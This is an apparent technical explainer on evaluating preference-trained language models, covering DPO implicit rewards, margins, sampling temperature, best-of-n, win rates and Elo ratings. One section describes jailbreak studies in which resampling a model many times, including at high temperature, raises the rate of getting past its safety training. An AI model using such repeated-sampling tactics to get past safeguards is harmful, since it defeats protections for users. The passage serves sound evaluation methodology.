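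The average implicit reward of a policy's own responses is positive even when training makes the policy worse. If someone reversed every label in the example and trained with a coefficient of 1, the mean reward would fall from 0.7 to 0.26, but the average implicit reward would be 0.19.

The sign of a run's average implicit reward depends on which responses the developer scores. Averaged over the reference policy's responses, the implicit reward is $-\beta$ times the KL divergence in the other direction. This average is −0.327 for a coefficient of 1 and −0.606 for a coefficient of 0.5.

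Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses the identity to set a threshold. It learns from single responses labelled good or bad, so it has no rejected response whose reward it can subtract. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) lists KTO's objective as comparing each implicit reward with $\beta$ times the KL divergence. A response is above this threshold if its implicit reward is higher than the average for the policy's own responses.

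### Why margins disagree in practice

Margins agree exactly only if both runs have reached the optimum for the same reward. All margins start at zero, and how fast they grow depends on the coefficient $\beta$. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) derive in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a small gradient step changes implicit rewards in proportion to $\beta^2$. Early in training, halving $\beta$ should therefore cut the margins to about a quarter with plain gradient descent, or to about half with an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales the gradients. The run with the smaller margin may only need more training steps.

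Margins differ even between runs whose settings are identical apart from the random seed. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with eight seeds, using a version of DPO that averages log-probabilities over tokens. The margin reached 3 after 84 to 98 steps and 5 after 112 to 138 steps. The final margins, after 180 steps, ranged from 6.08 to 7.68, so a difference of 1.6 between two such runs could come from the seed alone.

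Longer training doesn't guarantee agreement either. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out that a policy with a limited number of parameters can express only some reward functions. If the true reward isn't among them, no setting of its parameters can match all the ideal margins.

Pollanen (2026, *The Viscosity of Logic*) trained Mistral-7B for 200 steps at each of 13 coefficient values. The final margin was 1.4 at a coefficient of 0.0005, 7.3 at 0.008, 4.5 at 0.012 and 8.3 at 0.1. Pollanen describes a larger coefficient as stronger alignment pressure, although in the penalized objective it means a larger penalty for departing from the reference policy. Either way, the margins show no steady trend that a developer could correct for.

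#### Unanimous preferences

As with reward models, margins can also grow without limit when raters all agree. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, introduced IPO to prevent this. Their argument starts from a family of objectives,

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\,\Psi\big(P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

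where $\mu$ is a fixed opponent and $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains that DPO corresponds to the log-odds, $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, if the Bradley-Terry model holds. The log-odds are infinite when all raters agree. No finite penalty can outweigh an infinite gain, so a response that always loses gets a probability of zero whatever the KL coefficient.

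*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) describes the result as overfitting to the preference data at the expense of the KL term. A separate reward model would usually reduce the problem, because in practice it assigns a finite reward gap to a pair even when every label prefers the same response. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) notes that DPO loses this regularization when it removes the reward model.

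IPO uses the preference probability itself, $\Psi(q)=q$, which can't exceed 1. Suppose the reference policy and the opponent each produce the same two responses equally often, and a share $p$ of raters prefer the first. The first response then wins against the opponent with probability $\frac12(p+\frac12)$ and the second with probability $\frac12(1-p+\frac12)$. The ideal margin is the difference between these probabilities, $p-\frac12$.

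| Share of raters who agree | Ideal DPO margin | Ideal IPO margin |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| 88% | 2.0 | 0.38 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.49 |
| 100% | No limit | 0.50 |

With unanimous raters, IPO's optimal policy gives the preferred response 62% of the time at a coefficient of 1 and 99.3% of the time at 0.1, so the coefficient still controls how far the policy moves. But when each pair has one label, IPO's target margin is 1/2 for every pair, as *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out, so margins no longer distinguish easy pairs from hard ones. Some papers write the IPO loss with its minimum at a margin of 1 instead, which doubles the target gap in log-ratios at the same coefficient.

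#### References, precision and length

If the reference model is unavailable, evaluators sometimes set its probability to 1, according to *Reward Auditor*. The score is then $\beta\log\pi(y\mid x)$, which includes the reference policy's existing preference. In the three-response example, the margin of c over a drops from 2 to 1.08 when $\beta = 1$ and to 1.54 when $\beta = 0.5$, so the two optimal runs no longer agree on the margin.

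The precision of the stored weights also matters. Yuan trained small add-on weights, called adapters, on a model compressed to 4 bits per weight, then measured the same adapters on the uncompressed model.

| Type of training pair | Margin with 4-bit weights | Margin with 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed answers against degraded ones | 8.12 | 2.47 |
| Correct software tool against wrong tool | 4.92 | 4.02 |
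| All pairs | 7.12 | 2.95 |

Numerical precision affects which type of pair has the larger margin, so a developer should check that two margins from compressed models were measured in the same number format before comparing them.

In ordinary DPO, the implicit reward adds up the log-ratios of all the tokens in a response, so it tends to be larger in magnitude for longer responses. Yuan's version avoids this by dividing by the number of tokens, but its margins are in different units. With Yuan's coefficient of 0.5, a margin of 7 is a gap of 14 nats per token. If that gap came entirely from a 100-token rejected response, ordinary DPO with a coefficient of 0.1 would give a margin of 140.

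SimPO, a variant of DPO, also averages over tokens, but it drops the reference policy altogether. Its reward is

$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. A response with an average log-probability of −0.8 and a coefficient of 2.5 has a reward of −2. SimPO rewards can't be positive, and they don't start at zero. Meng and colleagues recommend coefficients between 2.0 and 2.5, many times the 0.1 that is common in DPO. The coefficient in SimPO sets the scale of the reward differences and doesn't penalize distance from a reference policy.

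### Equal margins, different models

Two runs can reach almost the same margin while moving the preferred and rejected responses very differently. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. ACPO is their variant of DPO, which pushes less hard against the rejected response once the margin reaches a target that grows with length. Both runs used a coefficient of 0.1. The last column gives the model's score on POPE, which tests whether it correctly identifies the objects in a picture.

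| | Preferred reward | Rejected reward | Margin | POPE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 88.5 |
| DPO | About 2 | About −25 | About 27 | 86.9 |
| ACPO | About 10 | About −20 | About 30 | 89.2 |

The margins differ by about a tenth, but DPO lowered the POPE score and ACPO raised it slightly. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to a collapse in the probability of preferred responses, but their figures suggest a milder decline. A reward of 2 at this coefficient means the log-probability of preferred responses was still about 20 nats higher than before training. DPO had lost part of an earlier gain, which the margin alone would not show. Huang and colleagues left SimPO out of their plot of margins because its rewards are on a different scale.

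In Yuan's runs, the fall in the probability of rejected responses accounted for at least 96% of the margin. The loss included an extra term to keep preferred responses probable, and their implicit rewards stayed close to zero. The effect on the model's abilities varied by task:

| Task | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Extract details from a company filing | 97.5% | 97.0% |
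| Write a correct tool call | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Sort a question into one of five categories | 93.8% | 63.6% |

None of the preference pairs involved sorting questions. Accuracy on sorting was lowest, at 58.7%, when the margin was about 3, and recovered a little as the margin rose to 6.7, so neither a small margin nor a large one was a good guide to the drop in accuracy. Yuan didn't train a model without the extra term, so the experiment can't show which part of the loss function caused the drop.

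In Pollanen's experiments, the correlation across the 13 coefficients between the final margin and performance on logic questions was −0.91 for LLaMA-2-7B and 0.27 for Mistral-7B. The LLaMA result is weak evidence that larger margins harm reasoning, because there were only three logic questions and Pollanen describes the model's logic scores as nearly flat. The opposite signs in two models of the same size are better evidence against choosing a coefficient by its margin.

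### How well implicit rewards rank responses

Developers also use implicit rewards to label new pairs of responses, which requires only that the better response in each pair get the higher reward. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared implicit rewards with explicit reward models, which produce a score directly. They trained both kinds of reward model on the same preference data, starting from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The explicit model was more accurate in 52.4% of comparisons between the two on held-out pairs from the same dataset, and in 95.2% on pairs from other datasets.

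The differences were modest, but they affected training. Across five shifts in the data, the accuracy of implicit rewards dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most. Lin and colleagues gave a 2-billion-parameter model two more rounds of DPO on newly labelled responses. Its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with labels from the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with labels from the implicit one.

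One proposed explanation was that an implicit reward model must learn a harder task, because raising the reward of correct answers also means learning to generate them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is hard in general. They trained 1-billion-parameter models to tell correct routes from incorrect ones. The implicit reward model had a test accuracy of 0.993, compared with 0.980 for the explicit model, but it generated no correct routes for any of the networks.

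An implicit reward measures the relative change in a response's probability, so a response can have a high implicit reward and still be very unlikely. Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can separate correct from incorrect responses by a margin $\delta$ while raising the total probability of correct responses by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. For a margin of 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. A model that started with one chance in $10^{20}$ of writing a correct answer would still almost never write one.

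A positive margin shows that training moved the policy toward the preferred response relative to the rejected one, but the policy may still be more likely to write the rejected one. In the three-response example with a coefficient of 2, response b has an implicit reward 1 point higher than response a, but the policy is slightly more likely to write response a. With ordinary text, Meng and colleagues found that after DPO, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

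Razin and colleagues argue that implicit rewards are weaker because they depend on exact wording. An explicit reward model scores a network's internal representation of the whole response, which tends to be similar for sentences that mean the same thing. An implicit reward depends on the probability of each token, and raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of other words that could fill the same place, even synonyms.

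In one experiment, explicit and implicit reward models were trained to prefer statements of agreement over statements of disagreement. Both kinds ranked the original statements perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit ones were about 2% accurate. Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit models had learned to prefer paraphrased disagreement. The setup was extreme, with only four wordings each for agreement and disagreement.

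The pattern was weaker in realistic data. Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on general chat comparisons. Explicit reward models usually did better on held-out chat responses and on paraphrased or translated versions of them, while implicit ones did as well or better on mathematics and code. This qualifies the 2024 finding that explicit models do better almost everywhere outside their training data, although the earlier tests used mostly chat and summaries. If two DPO runs used different training data, the run whose data is worded more like the test responses may rank them better for that reason alone.

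### Reading a DPO log

To see what the columns of a DPO log would show in a perfect run, suppose the reference policy in the three-response example writes both responses in each pair, raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, and training reaches the optimum.

| KL coefficient | Preferred reward | Rejected reward | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | −0.41 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −0.08 | −0.58 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | −0.36 | −0.86 | 0.50 |

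So a negative reward for preferred responses doesn't by itself mean that training failed. When the reference policy wrote the responses, the average over both columns has to be negative, because it equals $-\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy to the trained one. The share of pairs with a positive margin is also the same in every row, at 78% excluding pairs of identical responses. No policy could do better, because raters sometimes pick the worse response. A much higher share on the training pairs suggests that the model has memorized labels.

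Dividing a logged reward by the run's coefficient gives the change in log-probability since the start of training. For example, a logged reward of −0.5 for preferred responses at a coefficient of 0.1 is a fall of 5 nats, which makes a typical preferred response about 150 times less probable. At a coefficient of 0.5, the same reward is a fall of 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7. Dividing again by response length makes runs on short and long responses easier to compare.

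If the margin widens while both rewards fall, probability has moved to responses outside the logged pairs. IPO doesn't prevent this. Its loss limits the gap between the two log-ratios but not the policy's distance from the reference, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* notes. The Cal-DPO variant adds a calibration term to keep the preferred response's reward from falling. The standard columns can't show where the probability went, because they contain none of the policy's own responses. It may have gone to harmless rewordings or to responses with the opposite meaning. In the second case, a model trained to prefer refusals can end up refusing less often.

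## How do sampling temperature and the number of samples change a score?

To find out where a DPO run has moved the policy's probability, a developer has to sample responses from the policy and score them, which requires choosing a temperature and a number of samples per prompt. Either choice can change the score as much as a training run does, even though the model's weights stay the same.

### What temperature does to a trained policy

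A language model gives each possible next token a number, and the softmax function turns those numbers into probabilities. The standard formula for sampling at temperature $T$ divides the numbers by $T$ before applying softmax (Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024, *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization*). This raises each token's original probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 favors likely tokens more strongly, and a temperature of 0 always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

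If each response is a single token, as we can assume in the three-response example, sampling the optimal policy at temperature $T$ gives

$$\pi_{\beta,T}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_\beta(y\mid x)^{1/T}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1/T}\,e^{r(x,y)/(\beta T)}.$$

Lowering the temperature therefore isn't the same as lowering the KL coefficient $\beta$. With $\beta=1$, sampling at $T=0.5$ and retraining with half the coefficient both turn the reward factor into $e^{2r}$, but the lower temperature also squares the reference probabilities. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) treats the exponents on these two factors as separate settings and shows that the resulting policy is optimal for a KL penalty measured from the tempered reference policy. In the example, the tempered reference policy produces response *a* 66% of the time instead of 50%.

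The mean scores in the three-response example are:

| Policy | Greedy | $T=0.5$ | $T=1$ | $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.447 | 0.700 | 0.847 |
| $\beta=2$ | 2 | 1.058 | 1.028 | 1.014 |
| $\beta=1$ | 2 | 1.624 | 1.350 | 1.180 |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 2 | 1.956 | 1.764 | 1.472 |

Lowering the temperature from $T=1$ to $T=0.5$ raises the score of the policy trained with a coefficient of 1 from 1.350 to 1.624, without further training. To get the same score at $T=1$, a developer would have to retrain with a coefficient of about 0.64. The lower temperature also reduces the starting model's score, because that model's most likely response is the worst one. The gain from training is therefore 0.650 at $T=1$ but 1.177 at $T=0.5$.

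Sampling two runs at different temperatures can reverse their ranking. The policy with a coefficient of 0.5 scores higher than the one with a coefficient of 1 at any shared temperature above zero. But it scores 1.472 at $T=2$, which is less than the other policy's 1.624 at $T=0.5$.

Greedy decoding has a different problem. It gives all three trained policies a score of 2, even though the one with a coefficient of 2 gives response c only 35% of the time at $T=1$. The greedy score depends only on which response is most likely, so it jumps from 0 to 2 when the coefficient falls below about 2.2 and doesn't change as the coefficient falls further.

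A higher score at a low temperature may not be due to preference training at all. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) distinguishes tempering without a reward from training on a task reward. In its tests of 3-billion-parameter models, sharpening the distribution at sampling time could be competitive with reinforcement learning on accuracy.

The best temperature also depends on the prompts. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 81.6% of school mathematics problems correctly with greedy decoding, 79.2% at a temperature of 0.6 and 78.3% at 1.0. They then trained a small add-on network to choose the temperature for each prompt, and it learned to pick low temperatures for mathematics and high ones for short stories, which were scored by a reward model. Using one temperature for all prompts can therefore favor one run over another if the runs are good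 at different tasks.

### Temperature at each token

Real responses have many tokens, and sampling software applies the temperature to each in turn, so the formula above is only an approximation. *Power-SMC* (2026) attributes the difference to the rescaling step happening at every token instead of once over all complete responses.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that the two procedures give different distributions. An example adapted from the paper shows that the difference can matter for safety. Suppose a model refuses a request 45% of the time, always in the same words. Otherwise it complies, using one of two equally likely wordings that begin with the same token.

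| Response | $T=1$ | $T=0.5$ over whole responses | $T=0.5$ at each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 45% | 57% | 40% |
| Compliance, first wording | 27.5% | 21% | 30% |
| Compliance, second wording | 27.5% | 21% | 30% |

The refusal is the most likely complete response, so sharpening over whole responses makes it more common. But the first token only decides between refusing (45%) and complying (55%), so sharpening that choice makes refusals less common. To get the whole-response result, the sampler would have to raise the probability of each possible continuation of a first token to the power $1/T$, add up the results, and multiply that token's weight by the sum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) makes the general point that matching the whole-response distribution at one token requires information about everything that could follow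 it.

Two methods get closer to the whole-response distribution. Karan and Du's sampler repeatedly picks a random position in a draft, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the rewrite according to its probability. On mathematics, coding and science questions, base models sampled this way scored close to the same models after reinforcement learning with GRPO, and sometimes higher. Wang and colleagues instead draw $n$ complete candidates and pick one at random, weighted to correct for the desired temperature and reward. The KL divergence between the target distribution and the resulting one shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

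### One sample, the best sample and any failure

Drawing several responses to each prompt allows a developer to report at least three different numbers: the mean score of one response, the score of the best response, and the chance that at least one response fails. Suppose response a in the example counts as a failure. For the policy with a coefficient of 1, sampled at $T=1$, the three numbers are:

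| Samples per prompt | Mean score | Expected best score | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.350 | 1.350 | 18% |
| 4 | 1.350 | 1.950 | 55% |
| 16 | 1.350 | 2.000 | 96% |

Taking more samples from a policy raises both its best score and its failure rate, even though the policy itself hasn't changed. Comparing best scores from different numbers of samples can also hide the effect of training. With four samples, the untrained reference policy has an expected best score of 1.528, higher than the trained policy's score of 1.350 with one sample.

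If a share $p$ of responses to a prompt fail, the chance of at least one failure in $K$ independent samples is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

A failure with probability $p=0.01$ per sample has a $1-(1-p)^K \approx 0.98$ chance of appearing at least once in $K=392$ independent samples.

The any-of-$K$ rate for a set of prompts also depends on how failures are spread across the prompts. Suppose a model always fails on 20 of 100 prompts and never on the others. Its single-sample failure rate is 20%, and so is its any-of-49 rate. A second model that fails 20% of the time on every prompt has the same single-sample rate, but its any-of-49 rate is above 99.9%. Concentrated failures are easier to find and fix, and they leave fewer prompts on which a persistent user can get a failure by retrying.

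The number of samples can also change which model ranks higher. Karan and Du cite studies of reasoning tasks in which models trained by reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but their base models solved more problems when given many attempts. Samples can also be combined by taking the most common answer. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that a majority vote over eight answers at a tuned temperature raised accuracy on school mathematics from 81.6%, the score for the best single-answer setting, to 87.5%.

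### A comparison of one sample with 392

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found unequal sampling in a published comparison of two methods for getting past a chatbot's safety training. The original researchers reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31 and concluded that the first method was more effective. That method drew eight responses under each of 49 decoding settings, or 392 responses per prompt. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a judge decided whether it counted as a success. The second method searched for an effective prompt over 500 steps, but the judge evaluated only one response to the final prompt.

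Chouldechova and colleagues treat the 0.89 as the rate at which at least one of 392 attempts succeeds. This is a simplification because the scoring model could miss a successful response, but in their tests using the scoring model lowered the rate only modestly. They compare the mismatch to judging one medical treatment by two-year survival and another by three-year survival. A fairer test would have given the second method 392 attempts too, taken from its 500 steps.

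Converting the 0.89 into a single-sample rate requires results for each prompt. Even if all 392 samples had used the same settings, the single-sample rate could have been anywhere from 0.0056 (if every prompt were equally vulnerable) to 0.89 (if each prompt either always or never succeeded). The reported 0.31 falls well inside that range.

Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the first method on the same 100 prompts, drawing 49 responses under each decoding setting and adding temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0. For a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the single-sample success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature, because higher temperatures raised the success rate slightly above zero on some prompts, even though they lowered it on many others. The 7-billion-parameter chat model's single-sample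 rate rose more clearly with temperature.

Unequal numbers of attempts can also make an elaborate attack look more useful than it is. Another published study gave each of 17 attack methods about 50 attempts, but its baseline was a single response to the plain request. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the baseline's success rate was 0.31 and the best method's was 0.88. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain request 50 attempts at a temperature of 2.0, and its success rate rose to 0.83. They used a different judge, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 is uncertain, but most of the best method's apparent advantage could come from repetition alone.

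### Do rankings survive a change in temperature?

Temperature hardly affects scores in some evaluations. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) measured the cultural values of language models with 224 short scenarios, each offering two defensible choices. A model's score is the share of its choices that favor one side, such as secular over sacred values. They tested eleven models at temperature 0 and again at the temperature each vendor recommends.

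No model's score changed significantly between the two temperatures. The rank correlation was 0.966 on one value scale and 0.989 on the other. A combined measure of agreement was 0.962, where 1 means identical rankings and random rankings would average 0.5. The rankings changed slightly more than they would between repeated runs at a single temperature. With 112 scenarios per scale, the test could have missed small shifts in individual scores.

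Safety refusals were less stable. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five random seeds per temperature. A judge labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the share of requests whose five labels were not all the same.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 | Qwen 3 |
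|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 moved Llama from second to last in consistency and Qwen 3 from last to second. The average rate of full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, but Larsen cautions that this may reflect incoherent responses rather than safer behavior. For Llama, a single sample matched the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time with greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1.

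The two studies differ most in what they count. Didenko and colleagues average over single choices, so a choice that a model makes 1% of the time has almost no effect on its score. Larsen's measure, like an any-of-$K$ rate, changes whenever one of five responses differs from the others. The task also affects how much temperature changes a score. A model that picks one of two options 95% of the time at $T=1$ picks it 99.7% of the time at $T=0.5$, so temperature barely changes the average when preferences are strong. A forced choice also leaves less room for the rambling or broken text that high temperatures can produce in longer responses. Stable average rankings at ordinary temperatures are therefore weak evidence about rare failures, and they provide no evidence about a comparison that gives one model more attempts than another.

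### The judge's own temperature

When the judge is a language model, its temperature affects the score as well. Suppose a judge prefers model A's response with probabilities of 60%, 60% and 10% on three prompts. If the judge samples its verdicts at temperature 1, A's expected win rate is 43%. A greedy judge always picks the likelier verdict, so A wins two of the three prompts and moves from losing to winning with the same responses, at a win rate of 67%.

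Greedy decoding doesn't guarantee repeatable results. Didenko and colleagues cite a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one model at temperature 0 produced 80 different responses, because a calculation's result can depend on which other requests the server handles at the same time. In Larsen's experiment, noise in the judge alone accounted for at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 inconsistent requests at temperature 0. Collecting several verdicts per pair at temperature 1 averages out much of this noise and still shows how closely divided the judge was, which a single greedy verdict does not.

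## Do win rates, Elo ratings and ranks avoid the problem of scale?

Win rates, Elo ratings and ranks avoid the problem of arbitrary scales because they are based on choices between two responses, which have no units. If the judge picks the response with the higher reward, doubling every reward or adding 10 to each changes none of the judge's choices, so the win rates, Elo ratings and ranks stay the same. But they still depend on the opponent, the judge and the prompts, and they don't measure how much better or worse a response is.

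### Quantile scores

One way to remove a reward model's units is to replace each score with its rank among other responses to the same prompt. The quantile score of a response is the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, use a version that counts ties as half:

$$q(x,y)=P_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(r(x,z)<r(x,y)\big)+\tfrac12\,P_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(r(x,z)=r(x,y)\big).$$

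In the three-response example, the reference policy gives responses a, b and c with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so their quantile scores are 0.25, 0.65 and 0.90.

Balashankar and colleagues prove three properties of quantile scores. A response with a higher reward never has a lower quantile score. Any strictly increasing transformation of the reward leaves the quantile scores unchanged. For any reference policy and reward model, if no two responses tie, the quantile scores of the reference policy's own responses are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

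The second property holds for each prompt separately. The two reward models in the recipe and medical example therefore give identical quantile scores, and they still would if one also stretched its medical scores and compressed its recipe scores. EPIC removes only a shift for each prompt and a single scale factor shared by all prompts.

A policy's average quantile score equals its win rate against the reference policy if the judge always picks the higher reward and splits ties evenly. The share of reference responses that score no higher than the policy's response has the same average when there are no ties, but ties inflate it. In the example, the untrained policy would average 0.69 against itself instead of 0.5.

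The next table gives win rates against the reference policy for two kinds of judge. One always picks the response with the higher reward. The other is a group of raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model, so they sometimes pick the response with the lower reward.

| Policy | Mean reward | Win rate, judge always picks higher reward | Win rate, Bradley-Terry raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.700 | 50% | 50% |
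| $\beta=2$ | 1.028 | 61% | 57% |
| $\beta=1$ | 1.350 | 71% | 63% |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 1.764 | 84% | 71% |
| $\beta=0.25$ | 1.972 | 89% | 75% |

The two teams that used a coefficient of 1, the second with doubled rewards, logged mean rewards of 1.350 and 3.528. With the first kind of judge, their policies have win rates of 71% and 84%. These win rates don't depend on the units of reward, so the gap between them reflects a real difference between the policies. But either policy could have a win rate of 71%, depending on the judge. Calculating win rates by putting reward margins through the logistic function makes them depend on scale again, because doubling the rewards changes the result.

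Quantile scores can also serve as training rewards. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, point out that this makes KL coefficients comparable between tasks whose original rewards had different scales. It also settles the missing term in the implicit reward. If there are no ties, the term is

$$\beta\log Z=\beta\log\big[\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)\big]$$

for every prompt, or about 0.77 when $\beta=0.1$. With ordinary rewards, a developer would have to estimate $Z$ from samples. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that if the rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a usable estimate at $\beta=0.1$ would take about $10^{40}$ samples.

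For implicit rewards, ranking the responses to one prompt removes both the coefficient and the missing term. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) compare training methods by how well the trained models recover a known ranking of five responses. They measure the rank correlation and the share of prompts with the correct top response. Before training, they discarded rankings in which neighbouring responses had similar reward scores, so the size of the differences still determined which prompts were included.

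### Win rates that say nothing about quality

Best-of-$n$ shows most clearly how the units drop out. Suppose a policy writes $n$ responses, a reward model keeps the best one, and the opponent is a single new response from the same policy. All $n+1$ responses come from the same distribution, so without ties each is equally likely to score highest. The opponent wins only if its one response is the highest, which gives

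$$W=1-\frac{1}{n+1}=\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

Best-of-$n$ has a win rate of 80% for $n=4$, 94% for $n=16$ and 98.5% for $n=64$. The same result follows from a lemma in *InfAlign* that best-of-$n$ multiplies the probability of a response with quantile score $q$ by $nq^{n-1}$, so the average quantile score is $\int_0^1 q\cdot nq^{n-1}\,dq=n/(n+1)$. By symmetry, keeping the worst of $n$ responses gives a win rate of $1/(n+1)$, or 20% for $n=4$. Ties pull these win rates toward 50%, so best-of-2 wins 64% of the time in the three-response example instead of 67%.

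The formula doesn't depend on the quality of the reward model either. If a reward model gave every response a random score, best-of-4 would still have a win rate of 80% under that model, even though human raters would see no difference between the two sides. This is because the same random scores would determine both which responses were selected and which ones won.

Training has the same problem. A policy that reaches the optimum for quantile rewards with $\beta=0.1$ has a 90% win rate by the training reward and a KL divergence of 1.3 nats, whatever the reward model. Balashankar and colleagues prove this independence for a family of rewards based on quantiles. A win rate below 90% in such a run would show that training had not reached its optimum, but reaching 90% wouldn't show that anyone likes the responses better.

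For this reason they used a second, larger reward model as the judge, which agreed with human labels on about 77% of comparisons. With this judge, training on quantile scores had a higher win rate than IPO and other methods at the same KL divergence on helpfulness and harmlessness, and about the same win rate on summaries.

### Opponents and Elo ratings

Suppose run A beats its own base model 70% of the time and run B beats its own base model 60% of the time. Run A looks better until we learn that B's base model beats A's base model 65% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of winning add up along a chain of comparisons:

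| Comparison | Win rate | Log-odds | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A over A's base | 70% | 0.85 | 147 |
| Run B over B's base | 60% | 0.41 | 70 |
| B's base over A's base | 65% | 0.62 | 108 |
| Run B over run A, inferred | 54% | 0.18 | 31 |

Run B starts 0.62 ahead of run A. It gains 0.41 during training while run A gains 0.85, so run B finishes 0.18 ahead. Run B is therefore probably the better model, even though run A improved more.

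The last column uses the Elo system from chess. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, note that a rating difference can be converted to a win rate and back. The formula is

$$E_1-E_2=400\,\log_{10}\frac{W}{1-W},$$

so odds of 10 to 1 correspond to 400 points. Elo differences are log-odds in another unit. Only differences have a meaning, and ratings from two separate fits have unrelated zeros, as in the study of generative reward models, whose judges and gold evaluator each had their own scale.

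The conversion from win rate to Elo becomes unreliable near 100%. Going from 50% to 51% adds 7 Elo points, but going from 98% to 99% adds 122. With 805 prompts and one verdict on each, the 95% interval is about 48 Elo points wide at a win rate of 50% and about 300 at 99%, where the estimate depends on only eight losses. A model that wins every comparison has no finite rating. An opponent of roughly the same strength as the two runs therefore separates them much better than a weak one.

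Chaining win rates can also give wrong predictions when every rater follows the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Suppose half the prompts ask for code and half for prose. Model A scores 4 points higher than model B on code and the same on prose, so it wins 98% of the time on code, 50% on prose and 74% overall. Model B also beats model C 74% of the time. Adding the log-odds of these two overall win rates predicts that A beats C 89% of the time, but the true rate depends on which prompts give B its advantage over C. If B is 4 points ahead of C on prose only, A is 4 points ahead of C on both kinds of prompt and wins 98% of the time. If B is 4 points ahead on code only, A is 8 points ahead of C on code and level on prose, and wins 75% of the time.

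Win rates averaged over prompts can even form a cycle. If the ranking is A, B, C on a third of the prompts, B, C, A on another third and C, A, B on the rest, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two-thirds of the prompts, although the judgments on each prompt are consistent. The 54% for run B over run A is therefore an estimate to check by comparing the two runs directly on the prompts that matter.

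The choice of opponent can change which policy is best, as well as its win rate. Zhang and Ranganath prove that if the Bradley-Terry model holds for individual responses and there is no KL penalty, a single policy has the highest possible win rate against every opponent. Without the Bradley-Terry assumption, training against one opponent can produce a policy that does badly against another. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) includes the opponent in the definition of the quantity it estimates. A direct win rate needs only the preference probabilities for the pairs being compared, so it doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model, whereas a win rate inferred through a chain of comparisons does.

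### Judges with inconsistent preferences

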